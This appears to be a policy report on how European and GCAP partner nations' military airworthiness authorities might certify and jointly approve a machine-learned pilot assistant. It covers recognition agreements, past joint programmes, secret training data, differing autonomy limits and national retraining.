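The European Defence Agency runs a forum of national authorities that writes the European Military Airworthiness Requirements (EMARs). These closely follow the civil rules. EMAR 21 covers design, production and certification, and others cover maintenance, training and mechanics' licences. EMARs are binding in a country only if it adopts them in its own rules.

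EMACC, the common certification criteria, helps an authority draw up the certification basis for a particular aircraft. It grew out of the American handbook MIL-HDBK-516. As de Cacqueray and colleagues explain, EMACC maps existing civil and military standards to a common set of high-level, qualitative criteria. Two authorities can therefore start from the same criterion and choose different standards or numbers to meet it. For (b), both might require that the software doesn't endanger the aircraft, while one authority accepts one dangerous recommendation in 100,000 and the other accepts only one in a million.

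Shared wording doesn't settle every basic term either. According to the German military aviation office's presentation at the conference, two multinational bodies tried to define "servicing" by listing the tasks it includes and failed, partly because the EMARs already use the word for a type of maintenance. The difference matters because maintenance needs an approved organisation and certifying staff, whereas refuelling doesn't. Loading a retrained model into a visiting ally's fighter would be harder to classify, since the file changes how the aircraft behaves.

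Harmonisation loosens further in a crisis. Draft guidance that the European Defence Agency planned to publish in April 2026 leaves the EMARs unchanged but describes how a country can depart from them temporarily. Each country decides when a crisis exists. One air force could then fly with an updated model while its partner in the same formation was still waiting for the evidence.

### How far recognition goes

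Recognition means that one authority has examined another and is prepared to use its work. European authorities do this with a common four-part questionnaire, and recognition can be partial or one-sided. By October 2025, the United Arab Emirates had recognised Spain's authority on all four parts, but Spain had recognised the Emirates' authority only on the first.

The British Military Aviation Authority recognises regulators in 13 other countries (MAA, 2025). Each recognition has a stated scope and an expiry date.

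| Regulator | What Britain recognises | Expiry date in the list of 19 November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| France, procurement directorate | Aircraft certification, design and production | August 2029 |
| France, state aviation safety directorate | Maintenance approvals | August 2029 |
| Germany | Aircraft certification, design, production and maintenance | August 2026 |
| Italy | Aircraft certification, design, production and maintenance | June 2027 |
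| Norway | Continuing airworthiness and maintenance approvals | May 2027 |
| US Air Force | Aircraft certification and airworthiness processes | October 2026 |
| Japan | Not listed | Not applicable |

The German and American dates have passed, though Britain may have extended them, as it had already extended Belgium's by letter. A Norwegian maintenance approval could be useful to a British squadron, but Norway's entry doesn't cover aircraft certification.

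Even with a current entry, a foreign certificate doesn't count as a British one. MAA warns that reuse of another authority's evidence is "not automatically accepted", and the user must show that its original scope fits the intended British use. If Italy approved (b) after tests against two types of missile, for example, that approval would not cover a third type that the Royal Air Force expected to face.

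Countries can recognise each other's military airworthiness systems without sharing common rules. Canada's system is not based on the EMARs, yet Britain, France, Australia and the United States all recognise it. Being outside the European forum therefore doesn't, in principle, prevent Japan from being recognised, but someone would still have to examine its system.

### Tornado, Eurofighter and A400M

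Britain, West Germany and Italy developed the Tornado together, and Spain joined them for the Eurofighter. A joint agency, now called NETMA, manages both programmes for the governments. It places contracts and brings the national requirements together, but it is not an airworthiness authority. The four Eurofighter nations accepted the type jointly in June 2003, and each then cleared the aircraft for its own air force.

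The national Eurofighter fleets soon differed. Britain added laser-guided bombs to its early Eurofighters and declared them ready for ground attack in 2008, while Germany kept its early aircraft for air defence. The software on British and German Tornados had already diverged because the two countries modernised their aircraft under separate programmes. Aircraft delivered to a common design could have different configurations twenty years later, even when engineers could read their software line by line.

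Seven nations chose a different route for the A400M transport. EASA certified the basic aircraft as a civil type, and a joint committee handled the certification and qualification of its military functions. National authorities still issued the military approvals. France received the first aircraft in August 2013, about four years later than originally planned. Civil certification caused some of the delay, because the engine makers had to redo much of their work on the engine-control software to show that it met civil standards.

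The partners also reacted differently to the same accident. In May 2015 a new A400M crashed near Seville on its first flight, killing four of the six people on board. Three engines had lost power because calibration data was missing from their control computers. Britain, Germany and Turkey stopped flying their A400Ms, while France continued with urgent missions. The cause is as relevant to a learned assistant as the reaction, because a network also depends on a file of numbers that someone has to load correctly.

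Airbus is writing a wartime list of faults with which a crew may fly an A400M out of danger. In an example Airbus presented at the European Defence Agency's conference, the failure of two audio units would normally ground the aircraft, but the wartime list would allow an escape of at most two flights and six hours. The joint committee does not approve this list, and each national authority has to endorse its use, so one country could let its A400M take off while another grounds its own on the same runway with the same fault.

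### Where FCAS and GCAP stand

The Future Combat Air System (FCAS) was meant to give France, Germany and Spain a common fighter around 2040. Germany and France dropped the joint aircraft in June 2026 (Rinke, 2026, *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*). Airbus and its French partner Dassault had fought over who would control the design. The air forces also wanted different aircraft. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that France needed a fighter that could carry nuclear weapons and operate from an aircraft carrier, and that Germany currently did not (Space Daily, 2026, *Airbus says will back two new European fighter jets 'if clients request'*).

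France is developing its own fighter. According to UA.News' *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to industrial disputes*, the partners will keep working together on the "combat cloud", a network that links aircraft and drones. Some of the certification problem therefore remains even without a common fighter. If a French assistant ranks threats using tracks from a German aircraft, the French authority will need to know how reliable those tracks are.

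Germany plans to decide by the end of March 2027 whether to join the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) of Britain, Italy and Japan or start a new European project. Libertad Digital's *Alemania decidirá en marzo de 2027 a muy tardar qué hace* (2026) reports that German officials prefer a new project because the GCAP partners have already divided the industrial work. Sweden's Saab is a possible partner, and Spain will probably follow Germany. On 17 November, *Kampfjet-Nachfolge* (Linnemann, 2026) reported that the choice was still open and that Italy had voiced criticism.

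GCAP is further along, having finished its initial concept assessment and entered the design phase, according to *Japan-UK-Italy venture to open fighter development center in Japan in 2027* (2026). The partners want the aircraft in service from 2035 and plan to include AI support for pilots, according to Airforce Technology's *Edgewing opens Turin hub for GCAP fighter programme*.

A steering committee of the three governments directs the GCAP Agency, which manages the programme and places the contracts. The contractor is Edgewing, which BAE Systems, Leonardo and a Japanese industrial partner own equally. In April 2026 the agency awarded Edgewing a first joint contract worth £686 million. ASDNews' *Global Combat Air Programme Agency places contract with Edgewing* (2026) describes it as replacing work under three national contracts. A £4.6 billion contract followed in July.

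The most specific published statement on certification is in the programme's treaty, the *Convention on the Establishment of the Global Combat Air Programme* (2024), published by Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO. Article 12 tasks the agency with coordinating airworthiness and qualification "in support of national regulations and requirements", and Article 11 requires it to comply with each country's rules. Edgewing's *The ABC of the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP)* (2026) adds that the company will be the design authority throughout the aircraft's life and that its work includes airworthiness and certification.

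Together, these texts suggest that Edgewing will produce the evidence, the agency will coordinate it and three national authorities will decide. The governments do not appear to have published a more detailed plan, such as one that names a single authority to lead a technical review. If Germany joined, a fourth decision would have to be coordinated.

### Data that one partner will not share

Learning assurance requires reviewers to examine the data behind a model, but some of the most valuable combat data is secret. The GCAP treaty commits the partners to support the transfer of information "to the maximum extent possible", with due regard for national security, which leaves them room to refuse. FCAS had trouble sharing information before anyone trained a model for it. Antena 3's *Avionul european al viitorului e istorie* cites a report by the German broadcaster ZDF that Dassault refused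 to give Airbus patents or sensitive information.

Suppose Britain has recordings of an enemy missile that it won't show to Japan, and that this missile would appear in 5% of wartime engagements. Japanese reviewers test (b) in 3,000 other engagements without an unsafe recommendation, which limits the error rate there to about 0.1%. If they assume the worst about the missile they can't test, their overall limit is

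0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 5.1%

Britain could run the same frozen model on 300 secret engagements and report only the result. If none produced an unsafe recommendation, the limit for that part would fall to about 1%, and the overall limit to

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.15%

This is a large improvement that requires very little disclosure. But Japan would have to trust Britain's labels and choice of engagements, so a security-cleared Japanese observer should at least check the procedure. Britain would also take a risk by sharing the trained model, because an oracle attack might reveal which signals the model had learned to recognise.

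### Different rules on autonomy and risk

Britain might permit function (d), which acts unless the pilot stops it, Italy only (c), which waits for the pilot to accept, and Japan only advice. Edgewing could supply one product with different settings for each country. Each authority would then have to check that its setting prevents the forbidden functions from acting, and an Italian exchange pilot in a British squadron would have to learn that the assistant can now act without the pilot's acceptance.

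UA.News' *Britain, Italy and Japan confirm GCAP participation* reports that each country will decide for itself which uncrewed aircraft accompany the fighter. If these drones send tracks to the fighter, three versions of the same assistant may receive data from different sensors, with different delays and errors. An operational design domain written for the British drones may not cover the Japanese ones.

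Different risk limits are easier to handle if every country sees the same measurements. Suppose the evidence shows that bad advice causes no more than 5 fatal accidents per million flight hours. A country with a limit of 10 could approve the assistant, and one with a limit of 1 could refuse it or permit it only at high altitude. Both decisions would be consistent with the evidence, but the countries' pilots would have different permissions in the same type of aircraft and would need to know each other's before flying together.

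### When one model becomes three

The hardest problem begins after delivery. If each country retrains the common model twice a year on its own data, the three air forces will produce 60 versions in ten years. Each version would need its own tests and approval under that country's rules on changes.

National retraining also conflicts with Edgewing's role as design authority, which requires it to understand and answer for the design. Edgewing's new site in Turin will employ engineers from all three countries, according to Airforce Technology, and Italy may not want British and Japanese engineers to see its newest intelligence. If the Italian air force retrained the model in secret, Edgewing would be responsible for a version that some of its own engineers weren't allowed to inspect. The partners could make a national organisation responsible for the retrained part, but they would need to agree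 where Edgewing's responsibility ends.

### Joint authority, lead nation or separate approvals?

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main difficulty with a learned assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A joint authority decides for everyone | One decision for each version | It needs access to every partner's secret data |
| A lead nation reviews and the others recognise its findings | Less duplicated work | The lead reviewers may not see the others' data |
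| The partners share evidence and approve separately | Each country keeps its own rules and risk limits | Approvals can arrive at different times or conflict |

In civil aviation, European states have handed type certification to a common body, EASA. A military counterpart would avoid the three-way review, but the GCAP treaty does not create one. A shared military body would also be awkward if only one partner were at war, since that partner might want an urgent update that the others saw no reason to accept.

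A lead nation could review a well-defined component for all the partners. Italy, for example, might review the ground monitor. Britain already recognises Italian certification work, but that recognition expires eight years before the fighter is due. Britain and Italy would also have to examine Japan's certifying authority before they could rely on a Japanese review.

Separate approvals based on common evidence fit the treaty best, but the authorities may finish their reviews at different times. If each authority has an independent 90% chance of finishing its review of an update within six months, the chance that all three finish is 0.9³, or 73%. With Germany's as a fourth authority, it would be 66%. The partners could delay the update until the last authority had finished, or let their fighters fly with different models for a while.

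A mixture of shared and national parts looks more practical. The partners could agree on one ground monitor, one set of limits on what the assistant may command and one test procedure, then leave the network's weights and the secret tests to each country. The shared parts would stay the same when a country retrained its model, so the authorities would not have to review them each time.

As in a staged release, two different models could still turn their fighters towards each other. The partners could test every pair of models in 3,000 simulated formation flights. Three countries with one model each would need 9,000 flights, and four would need 18,000. A simulator can easily run that many, as long as each country is willing to lend the others a working copy of its model.
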